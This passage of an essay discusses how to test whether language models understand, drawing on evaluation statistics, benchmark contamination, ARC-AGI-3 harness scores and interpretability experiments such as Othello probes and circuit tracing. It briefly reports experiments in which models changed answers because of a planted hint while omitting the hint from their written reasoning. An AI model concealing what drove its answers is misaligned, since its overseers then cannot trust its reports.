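PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number, such as 0.001.

The definition therefore penalises absurd answers more than ordinary mistakes. A student who says that Constantinople fell in 1463 is ten years out, but one who says that it fell to Napoleon makes us wonder whether she understands anything about the subject. Someone can make quite a few ordinary mistakes and still pass, but can give hardly any absurd answers. "I don't know" scores very badly as an answer to "What is 1 + 1?" and very well as an answer to a famous unsolved problem.

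Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow occasional ridiculous answers, because people who understand a subject have lapses too. But what seems ridiculous depends on what the examiner finds easy. Someone who had only dealt with calculators might think it ridiculous that a mathematician can't multiply 4,783 by 2,961 in her head. An examiner who gives a machine zero for an odd mistake should be able to say why nobody who understood the subject could make it.

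### A thousand questions, or one explanation

Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, so the examiner has to choose some at random. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculated how much she can then conclude with 95% confidence:

| Questions asked | Lowest plausible true average, if the system scores 0.9 | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers, if it gives none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 3% |
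| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.03% |

The last column is easy to check. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance of getting none in n questions is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A thousand questions are often enough to settle the average score, but showing that ridiculous answers are very rare may take ten thousand. If a person marks each answer for $10, marking ten thousand costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again whenever the developers retrain the model.

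Teachers manage with far fewer questions, partly because they ask pupils to explain their answers. A pupil who explains how to carry digits in long multiplication has in effect shown how she would answer thousands of other questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate the reduction for a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once a system has given a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiner can use all her remaining questions on literature. Each of these is then about as informative as four of the original questions for estimating the average score, and about as informative as two for assessing ridiculous answers.

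The saving depends on their stated assumptions that the system used the procedure it described and would use it reliably wherever it applies. Both are doubtful for language models. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's suggestion that a certain answer was right. The hint changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

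Someone who can explain how a disease works can usually also predict its course and recognise an unusual case. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that it is unsafe to assume the same reliability in language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They compare a model to a jury with new members every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table and add their own. Some are experts, while others just count how often a name comes up, and the jury delivers a single verdict. A model's good explanation and its bad prediction may likewise come from different mechanisms.

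These doubts also give reason to question Leyton-Brown and Shoham's view that examining a system's internal state gives no useful information beyond how competently it answers questions. Their shortcut depends on whether the system used the procedure it described, and that is a fact about what happened inside it.

An examiner can keep most of the benefit by treating a machine's explanation as a prediction of how it will answer. If the machine describes long multiplication correctly, she can test it on numbers that need a lot of carrying, or on numbers much longer than people normally multiply. By the 3/n rule, sixty correct answers in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 5% on questions of that kind. She has to ask more questions than she would ask a child, but far fewer than ten thousand.

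### The table and the formula

Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, Block's enormous table of replies would understand whatever it could answer questions about. Chen and colleagues call this type of definition *ability-based* because it equates understanding with performance. A *model-based* definition equates understanding with having the right internal representations or processes, so a machine could meet one definition without meeting the other.

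Defenders of an ability-based account of understanding have to say which ability a set of good answers reveals, while defenders of a model-based account have to say whether someone understands if they have the right representation but don't use it. For example, if a brain scan showed that a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he kept misapplying the law, we would hesitate to say that he understood it.

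Either account can also include requirements about causal history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from months of conversation. Another woman called Alex is so similar that the same conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we say that the system understands only the Alex it has met, we are requiring a causal history. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that understanding love takes an experience the girl hasn't had, not that the girl is misusing the word.

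Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for assessing a claim that a system understands something:

1. Say exactly what the system is.
2. Say exactly what it is supposed to understand.
3. Choose an account of understanding, and say whether it includes a requirement about history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence is of the right kind for that account and broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the claim.
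5. Decide whether the system understands the target.

How we judge LOOK-UP and EQUATION, two programs that predict how far an object falls, depends on the third step. LOOK-UP, which uses a stored table, scored 83% on the original test, while EQUATION, which uses a formula that ignores air resistance, scored 76%. That test alone favours LOOK-UP, but a model-based account favours EQUATION.

New inputs can make the two accounts agree. Suppose that LOOK-UP gets 83% of the times in its table right and none of the others, while EQUATION gets 76% of both kinds right. If a fraction f of the questions are about times outside the table, LOOK-UP scores 0.83(1 − f). The ranking reverses when this drops below 0.76, which happens once f is more than about 0.084, or roughly one question in twelve. When half the questions are new, LOOK-UP scores about 42%.

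A program could also estimate distances between the table's entries. Without air resistance, an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 in three. The midpoint, 31.9 metres, is only about a metre more than the true distance for two and a half seconds. But if the table stops at ten seconds and the program extends the straight line through the last two entries to twenty, it predicts about 1,420 metres instead of 1,960. A question that is not in the table can therefore still reveal little if it is too close to the entries.

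The formula has limits too. It gives 17.6 kilometres for a skydiver who has been falling for a minute, but the actual distance is only about three. EQUATION's good answers are evidence that it captures how things fall when air resistance hardly matters, but not how they fall in general. The fourth step therefore requires narrowing the target to those cases. Within them, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, despite its lower score on the original test.

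LOOK-UP does have an advantage in causal history if somebody filled it in by measuring real falling objects, because its entries then include the effects of air. That is a good reason to trust the entries, but they don't give LOOK-UP an understanding of falling objects, any more than an accurate tide table gives its owner an understanding of the tides.

### Twenty questions that count as four

A test needs varied questions as well as new ones. Suppose an examiner asks whether a metal object or a wooden one feels colder to the hand. The metal one does in a cool kitchen, but the wooden one does in a hot sauna, because metal conducts heat to or from the hand faster. A program that always answers "metal", without any understanding of heat, will be right in every place cooler than the hand and wrong in every hotter one.

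If the examiner tosses a coin before each question to choose between a cool place and a hot one, the program is right half the time. Its chance of getting twenty questions right is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as for somebody guessing between two colas. Now suppose that she chooses only four places by coin toss and asks about five pairs of objects in each: spoons, bowls, door handles, benches and buckets. She still has twenty answers to mark. But if the program is right about the spoons in a given place, it is right about the buckets there too, so its chance of a perfect score is

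(½)⁴ = 1/16

Statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If n questions come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group go together, the questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twenty questions in groups of five and ρ = 1, this gives four. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) puts it, each group of perfectly correlated scores then "acts as a single independent observation".

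The problem is common. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on advice about maintaining industrial equipment, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average ρ was about 0.9, so about 40 questions gave only as much information as one independent question. The several thousand questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and the three best models were too close for the test to separate. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found groups of similar questions in every benchmark it examined.

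Random questions may also fail to expose a good shortcut. A shortcut that works 99% of the time has an 82% chance of answering twenty independent questions correctly, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. An examiner who suspects a particular shortcut can do much better by choosing a question on which it fails. Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* gives the example of BERT, an early language model that did well on a test of drawing inferences. Researchers noticed that certain words were clues to the answers. When they removed those clues, BERT did no better than chance.

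The figure of one in a million assumes that the program gets only one try. If developers build a thousand programs with different shortcuts and keep whichever does best, about sixty should pass the test that amounts to four independent questions. The chance that any of them passes the test with twenty independent questions is about one in a thousand. Once the questions are public, developers can train a model on them and the calculation no longer applies, so an examiner should write new questions after the model's training has finished.

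### The criterion

These considerations support a criterion that gives behaviour an evidential role:

There is good evidence that a system understands a subject if it correctly answers a broad range of new questions about the subject, including questions chosen to defeat shortcuts, and has far too little storage to hold the answers. Other evidence could still outweigh this.

The criterion limits storage to rule out memorisation. Block's table could pass any test of a fixed length, but Shieber's calculations show that nobody could build it. The same issue arises in tests of narrower scope. An examiner who combines a thousand objects, a thousand places, a thousand lengths of time and a thousand mishaps can ask a trillion questions. At a hundred bytes each, the answers would fill a hundred terabytes. A system that answers them with one terabyte of storage must be using the same stored material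 for many different questions. It may be using that material badly, so the criterion also needs questions that defeat shortcuts.

The evidence can be strong enough to change a doubter's mind. Suppose she thinks the odds are a thousand to one that a system doesn't understand the subject and instead uses a shortcut that gets each question right half the time. She also thinks a system that did understand would have an 80% chance of getting all twenty independent questions right. If the system gets them all right, the odds become about 840 to 1 in favour of understanding. If the questions overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the odds are still about 78 to 1 against. These figures are invented and ignore other explanations, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of questions.

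The criterion treats good answers as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in. It can therefore allow that Block's machine could answer well without understanding, and it can use understanding to explain good answers. *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) compares two people who pass the bar exam, one by memorising the answers and one by studying law. Their answers to new questions would soon differ, because only one of them knows the law.

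A rival criterion defines understanding partly by how the system reaches its answer. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, require a system to do its task correctly, to keep doing so when the material changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent person, and to rely mostly on information that such a person would find relevant. One of their examples pairs a passage about the philosopher Leo Strauss with a question about where the author of one of his books was born. A careful reader works out that "He" in "He was born in Germany" refers to Strauss, but a program could get the same answer by picking the place name closest to "born".

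Their requirement about relevant information is sensible, and it needn't force a machine to think like a person. They would accept predictions about patients' health based on drug interactions that no doctor had noticed, but not predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films. The requirement can also be partly tested from outside. In another of their examples, the question is which of two films, one from 1932 and one from 2003, came out earlier. If the examiner changes "earlier" to "later", the answer should change too. A program that ignores that word will get one of the two questions wrong.

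Under the evidential criterion, such a failure would count against the system, as would finding the examiner's questions in its training data or discovering an internal shortcut that explains its success. A poor result isn't conclusive either. Queloz and Beckmann point out that worse procedures inside a model may override a sound one, so the model does badly even though part of it produced the right answer.

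### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

Konigsberg objects to every criterion of this kind. He blames Turing for persuading AI researchers to count only behaviour as evidence, and compares them to the psychologists who for decades refused to study anything inside the mind. In outline, his argument is:

1. Several different mechanisms could produce any given output.
2. Some of them deserve to be called reasoning or understanding. Others, such as memorisation, don't.
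3. A behavioural test shows the output but not the mechanism.
4. So no behavioural test can establish that a system understands.

He doesn't think better benchmarks would help, because they too would show only outputs. He accepts that behaviour is necessary evidence but denies that it is ever sufficient.

The first three lines are true, but the conclusion follows only if "establish" means "prove beyond any possible doubt". Knowing that a crossword answer contains the letter R leaves thousands of possible words, but knowing five letters and the clue may leave only one. In the same way, many mechanisms could produce any single answer about heat, but far fewer could produce right answers about spoons, saunas, deserts and whatever else an examiner asks about. A lookup table could still produce all of those answers, but it would be too large to build.

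Konigsberg's own evidence supports this reply. He describes experiments in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. He takes this as a sign that the models had matched the problems to familiar ones without reasoning about them. He may be drawing that conclusion too quickly, since irrelevant numbers also confuse many children who can do arithmetic. But the researchers got their evidence by changing the questions and marking the answers, without looking inside the models.

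The same is true of his examples from psychology. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same solid object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the two positions, as if they were rotating the object in their minds. Psychologists inferred this mental rotation from how long people took to answer, which is behaviour.

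Konigsberg would say that such experiments go beyond the behavioural framework because they are designed to investigate a process. If he uses the term that way, the evidential criterion also goes beyond the framework, and the disagreement shrinks. His objection is still good against people who treat a score on a fixed benchmark as understanding, or who think that nothing inside a machine could matter.

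He is also right that we need more behavioural evidence from a machine than from a person, because a person's brain and upbringing are like ours. Training makes that evidence harder to interpret, because developers reward models for answers people like, and people like answers that sound thoughtful. An examiner should therefore grade what an answer says about heat or law, not how thoughtful it sounds.

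The reply can't rule out a process that nobody has thought of, which passes every feasible test and still isn't understanding. Konigsberg mentions this possibility, and it is a reason to look inside models whenever researchers can, but it doesn't justify treating all behaviour as equally uninformative in the meantime. A sceptic who suspects such a process can try to say where it would fail, and the examiner can then ask about that.

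Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who has a puzzling patient and wonders whether to trust a model that scores 95% on tests of diagnosis. She would like to know how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, and that is what she is consulting the model to find out. She can use the evidential criterion to determine that the model understands a good deal about medicine, but not whether it used that understanding this time. For that, she would need her own checks on the diagnosis or some evidence about how the model reached it.

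### What the criterion leaves out

The criterion's most important omission is experience. A system could answer every question about grief correctly, including questions nobody had asked before, and the examiner still wouldn't know whether it had ever felt anything. This hardly matters for understanding heat conduction, but it matters for understanding a grieving friend if that takes some experience of grief.

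Trott argues that scientists should define understanding so that it doesn't require sentience, because otherwise they will make no progress in testing for it. This is good advice for choosing a research topic, but it doesn't show that people who connect understanding with experience are wrong, since experience could be important to understanding even if it is hard to test for.

Chen and colleagues suggest another way experience and understanding could be connected. Perhaps only someone who has experienced love can form an adequate internal model of it, but understanding love consists in having the model, not the experience. If so, a machine without experience should reveal its lack of understanding somewhere in what it says about love, and we could detect this using the behavioural criterion. But if understanding love consists partly in the feeling itself, no set of answers would be enough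 to show that a machine understands it.

The criterion also doesn't test causal history, so it can't distinguish between the two women called Alex. And it depends on questions and answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that their definition leaves out the dog that understands a command and the friend whose embrace shows that he understands somebody's sorrow. An examiner could extend the criterion to the dog by varying the commands, but the embrace would be harder to assess.

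## How current language models fare

Sceptics and believers can both cite experiments on language models. In some, researchers test whether a model can use what it appears to know; in others, they look inside it for the representations and procedures that produce its answers. Many of the most detailed experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, or small networks built for the purpose, so they are better evidence of what can go right or wrong than of how often it does in the newest systems.

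### Explaining a rhyme scheme and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to write in the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when they asked about those words, it correctly answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

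Their explanation starts from why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone who thinks that the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose her. Mancoridis and her co-authors call a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person with the correct interpretation would get them all right. In symbols, let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have, and f* the correct one. A smallest possible set of questions S is a keystone if

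f in F, and f agrees with f* on all of S ⟹ f = f*

The inference assumes that the model's interpretation belongs to F. If a language model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does, its interpretation may lie outside F, and it can answer every question in S correctly while being wrong about much else.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often seven models fail to apply concepts they can define. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples were genuine, to produce its own examples, and to edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. The models got about 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong. They misjudged a little over a quarter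 of the examples, which the paper reports as a 55% error rate because its scale sets random guessing at 100%.

These models misapplied concepts they could define, which counts against the shortcut that Leyton-Brown and Shoham proposed, in which one good explanation substitutes for thousands of answers. It doesn't refute the view that understanding consists in behaviour, because misapplying a concept is behaviour too. Someone who holds that view can say that the models could define slant rhyme but couldn't do enough beyond that to count as understanding it.

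The study gives no error rates for people, so it is less clear how far the mistakes are peculiar to machines. It relies on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. That is convincing for the rhymes, but for the psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether an angry post is an example of it.

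Another objection is that a definition alone is a poor test of understanding, since anyone can memorise one. The researchers therefore also required a model to judge some examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, and found that this helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time would pass for only about 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

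The researchers also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the model in a separate conversation which of the two it was. The answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, but 32% of the time for GPT-4o and under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. So language models can largely avoid this kind of incoherence.

In a more general test, the models wrote follow-up questions to a standard exam, answered them and graded the answers. They were told to make some answers correct and others slightly wrong. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match the instruction, so either the answer or the grade was mistaken. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, the two least consistent of the nine models in the earlier test, came first and third in this one. The two tests probably don't measure a single quality of coherent understanding.

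All these models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for today's models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the percentages. A machine's good exam result still needs some support from tasks that require it to use the material the exam covered.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Evaluators also have to know whether a model saw the test problems in training. Developers used SWE-bench Verified to compare their models on real programming problems, in which a model must repair software and automatic tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed,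 27.6% of the set, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct repairs.

Leaked problems raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, but the errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a test accepts only a repair that gives a function a certain name, but the problem description doesn't include that name. A good programmer who is new to the problem will probably fail, while a model that saw the published repair in training may pass. Success on this problem is therefore a sign of memory. At least 82 problems, about 16% of the set, had faulty tests, which is more than enough to change the order of the top models.

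The audit supports sceptics of published scores, but it doesn't show that the models can't program. A model that has seen some of the problems may also be able to solve new ones.

### One model with two scores

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to make memory useless. In the original version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, blue squares might fall until they hit a red one. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) used these puzzles to distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which a model acquires in training, from *fluid* understanding, which would let it discover a new principle on the spot. They thought language models were much weaker at fluid understanding.

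That judgement now needs revising. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive environments that a system has to figure out by acting in them. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September.

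A *harness* is the software around a model that shows it the environment, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier history it can see. The Foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the Foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing them. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model can see.

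The two scores for GPT-6 Astra describe different systems, so they are not competing measures of how much it understands. Chen and colleagues distinguish a *trained system*, which is the model alone after training, from an *embedded system*, which is the model together with resources it can draw on as it runs. Both scores belong to embedded systems, which Chen and colleagues compare to graduates who have pencil and paper.

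We normally accept that a student understands long division even if she uses pencil and paper. If she loses her place when she works in her head, we blame her memory, but if the paper turns out to have the answers on it, we stop giving her the credit. Similarly, how much credit the model deserves for the 99.9% depends on what the harness contributed. If the harness only kept a good record of earlier moves, the model worked out the rules itself, and the lower score mostly reflects it losing track. If the harness also supplied strategies for this kind of environment, some of the credit belongs to the engineers. OpenAI's features are for managing context, which sounds more like keeping a record than supplying strategies.

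Even the lower score is evidence against the claim that language models can only handle what they have encountered before, but it doesn't prove that they can find the principle behind anything. These are small artificial worlds, and the companies had six months to train their models on similar ones. The Foundation said it wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra had general intelligence. Someone who thinks understanding depends on how a system gets its answers will also want to know what happened inside the model.

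### Finding a representation and showing that the model uses it

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. To find out whether these contain a certain piece of information, researchers can train a *probe*, a separate and usually much simpler program, to read it off. A linear probe for some feature takes a list of activations **x**, multiplies each by a weight, adds everything up and adds a constant:

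score = **w** · **x** + b

The probe classifies the feature as present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative. The researchers adjust **w** and b on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a probe that could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small model. They conclude that when a model gives a wrong answer, it has sometimes already determined the right one. The probe falls slightly short of showing this, because an outsider can detect a difference between the activations for true and false statements even if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

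In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations that seem to represent something, leave the input alone, and see whether the output changes as it should. Unlike a probe, which only reads the activations, an intervention can show that the model uses the representation. Similarly, if a house has two accurate thermometers and only one is wired to the boiler, reading them won't reveal which one the boiler depends on. Warming each by hand will, because only the wired one will make the boiler switch off.

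The classic experiment of this kind, from 2023, used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had excluded from its training data.

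Beckmann and Queloz report that the researchers used probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. These probes were nonlinear, so a critic could suspect that they were computing much of the board state themselves. Another team then found that linear probes succeeded almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When both teams changed the activations so that a disc belonged to the other player, or disappeared, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. The list of moves given to the model was the same as before, so the change must have come from its representation of the board.

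This refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can't represent whatever produced the sequence. But the representation had gaps, and near the end of a game the model seemed to rely less on it and more on simpler rules. Later work found many local rules, such as one that updated certain squares only when somebody played A4 and certain neighbouring squares were occupied.

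Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested Othello models differently. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a player who thinks in terms of boards will treat them alike. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, trained a model briefly on a hundred examples, and had it label new sequences. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model scored 0.70 for giving the same label to sequences that led to the same board, while a network of the same design that had never learned Othello scored 0.71.

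When they asked for a natural fact about the board, however, such as which player had more discs, the model that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught the model a good deal about boards, though not in a form that it applied to every new task. Another of their models often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but its errors left the set of legal moves correct, so it had kept the information that its original task required.

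### Good predictions without Newton

Othello has only 64 squares, and the gap between predicting and understanding may be wider in a more complex domain. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions from New York taxi rides. It nearly always produced valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

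In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues turned to planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't met. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

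F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Then they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one set of solar systems the program came up with

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even mention the distance. Other sets gave other formulas, all of them nonsense. The method itself worked, because when the researchers applied it to a simple program that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

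Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this on how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 was closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 12. It learned only a rough map of positions, which was too imprecise for calculating the distance that Newton's law requires.

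Liu's team gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received. When it received a hundred, a linear probe could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only two, the reverse was true. The network therefore resembled Kepler's model when given the longer history and Newton's when given the shorter one, and the Kepler-like version made better predictions.

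This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that such networks are unable to represent forces. It is weaker evidence that the network had discovered Newton's law. An object dropped from rest has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 metres after zero, one and two seconds. Take the last distance, subtract twice the middle one and add the first:

19.6 − 2 × 4.9 + 0 = 9.8

That is the acceleration due to gravity. The same sum works approximately for planets when the time steps are short. A network that has two positions and correctly predicts the third therefore has nearly everything needed to calculate the force, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find the force. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Showing that the network had what Vafa's team was looking for would require testing whether it could apply the force to a new problem.

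Both papers show that excellent predictions can come from very different workings, which supports the view that how a system reaches its answers matters. A defender of behavioural evidence can accept this. The network's predictions were evidence that it had captured how planets move, but they weren't good evidence that it had captured why, because nobody had yet tested it on forces. A network "without the right world model" may also still have a partial one, just as Kepler understood a good deal about planets without Newton's law of gravitation.

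Vafa's team also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 times, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in all three models' training data, so this looks like another case of knowing a principle without using it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces, so the models also had to work out what the numbers represented.

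### Inside larger models

Researchers have traced the change from memorising to using a principle in one small network. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and they trained the network on only some of them. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the rest right too.

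Beckmann and Queloz explain what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers meant making one turn after another. It combined the angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network did this on several circles at once, turning at different speeds, because only the right answer fits them all. The researchers disabled this mechanism at different stages of training, then disabled everything except it, and found that it had grown gradually while the network still relied on memory. The shift from memory to calculation is a working example of Levesque's contrast between an impossibly large book of sums and a pamphlet that teaches someone to add. It happened only when training penalised large weights.

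Claude 3.5, a commercial model, handles ordinary addition less elegantly. To add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates that the total is around 92, while others calculate that it must end in 5, or in 95, and the only total that fits is 95. Levesque would probably call this adding, because the model takes the numbers apart and combines the results. A sceptic could call it a collection of tricks, and both descriptions seem fair.

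In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a way to trace which internal features lead to a particular answer. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. In an example described by Keller and Eisenmann, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace showed that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" could also have produced the answer. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming poem, it picked out possible rhymes before it began the line that would end with one.

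The rhymes are a good example of how little we learn from the statement "it only predicts the next word." The model produces one word at a time, but it can select an early word to fit a later one.

An intervention is more informative when it produces a specific and sensible change. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When its researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is a poor guide to what the feature normally does. The swap from Texas to California is better evidence, because it changed the answer to the one a person would give after the same substitution.

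The tracing method has serious limits. It takes a lot of manual work, people can't interpret all the features, and it works only on some kinds of prompt. The findings show that a model can answer through a sensible intermediate step, but not how often it does.

### A mixture of good and bad mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which kinds of understanding language models have, instead of whether they understand, and propose three kinds. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one feature unites many appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects such features into facts, or tracks a changing situation like an Othello board. It has *principled* understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a procedure that covers them all, as the network did with addition.

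Their scheme is useful because researchers can look for each kind separately. It assumes that understanding consists of grasping connections. Many sceptics would agree, but they could still ask whether a model in which one feature activates another has *grasped* the connection between them. None of these experiments answers that question for someone who thinks grasping requires consciousness. The feature names could also be what McDermott called wishful mnemonics, since people chose them. The interventions reduce this risk because they test whether replacing a feature labelled "Texas" changes the model's output as it should if the feature represents Texas.

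Beckmann and Queloz don't think these findings justify trusting the models, because the good mechanisms are part of a "motley mix" with much worse ones. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about fruit, because the first argument's statements sounded wrong.

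A sceptic can make a strong case from the same material:

1. Training rewards a model for correct predictions, however it arrives at them.
2. A large model has room for an enormous number of narrow rules, which together could cover almost anything that resembles its training.
3. Such a model would answer most questions well, and would fail oddly when a familiar idea turned up in an unfamiliar task.
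4. Researchers have found this pattern in rhyme schemes, in Othello and in orbits.
5. So what looks like understanding is a large collection of narrow rules.

The first four steps are plausible, but the last goes too far if it covers everything a model does. The procedure for adding on a clock isn't narrow, since it gives the right answer for sums the network never saw, and the model that answered Sacramento used a step that works for other states. People also use plenty of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice when a shortcut is failing and look for a simpler principle behind the cases, whereas language models seem to lack any central control of this kind.

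It can also be hard to tell which ability a model lacks when it makes an odd mistake. In a standard test of whether someone can keep track of other people's beliefs, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate", and he concluded that it probably had no grasp of beliefs. Other researchers later found that many such mistakes disappeared when they spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann take this to show that the models often failed to understand transparent bags rather than beliefs, and they suggest that a model trained only on text has never seen through anything. If so, the result gives some support to the view that understanding needs contact with the world, but training on pictures,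 or a better description, might make up for the missing contact.

If models have only narrow rules from their training, as the sceptic argues, they should do badly wherever they have to discover a new rule. ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this prediction in March 2026 but no longer did by September. A sceptic can reply that six months of practice on similar environments gave the models more narrow rules. Researchers could test that by building environments unlike any that the companies had prepared for, or by tracing what a model does when it solves one.
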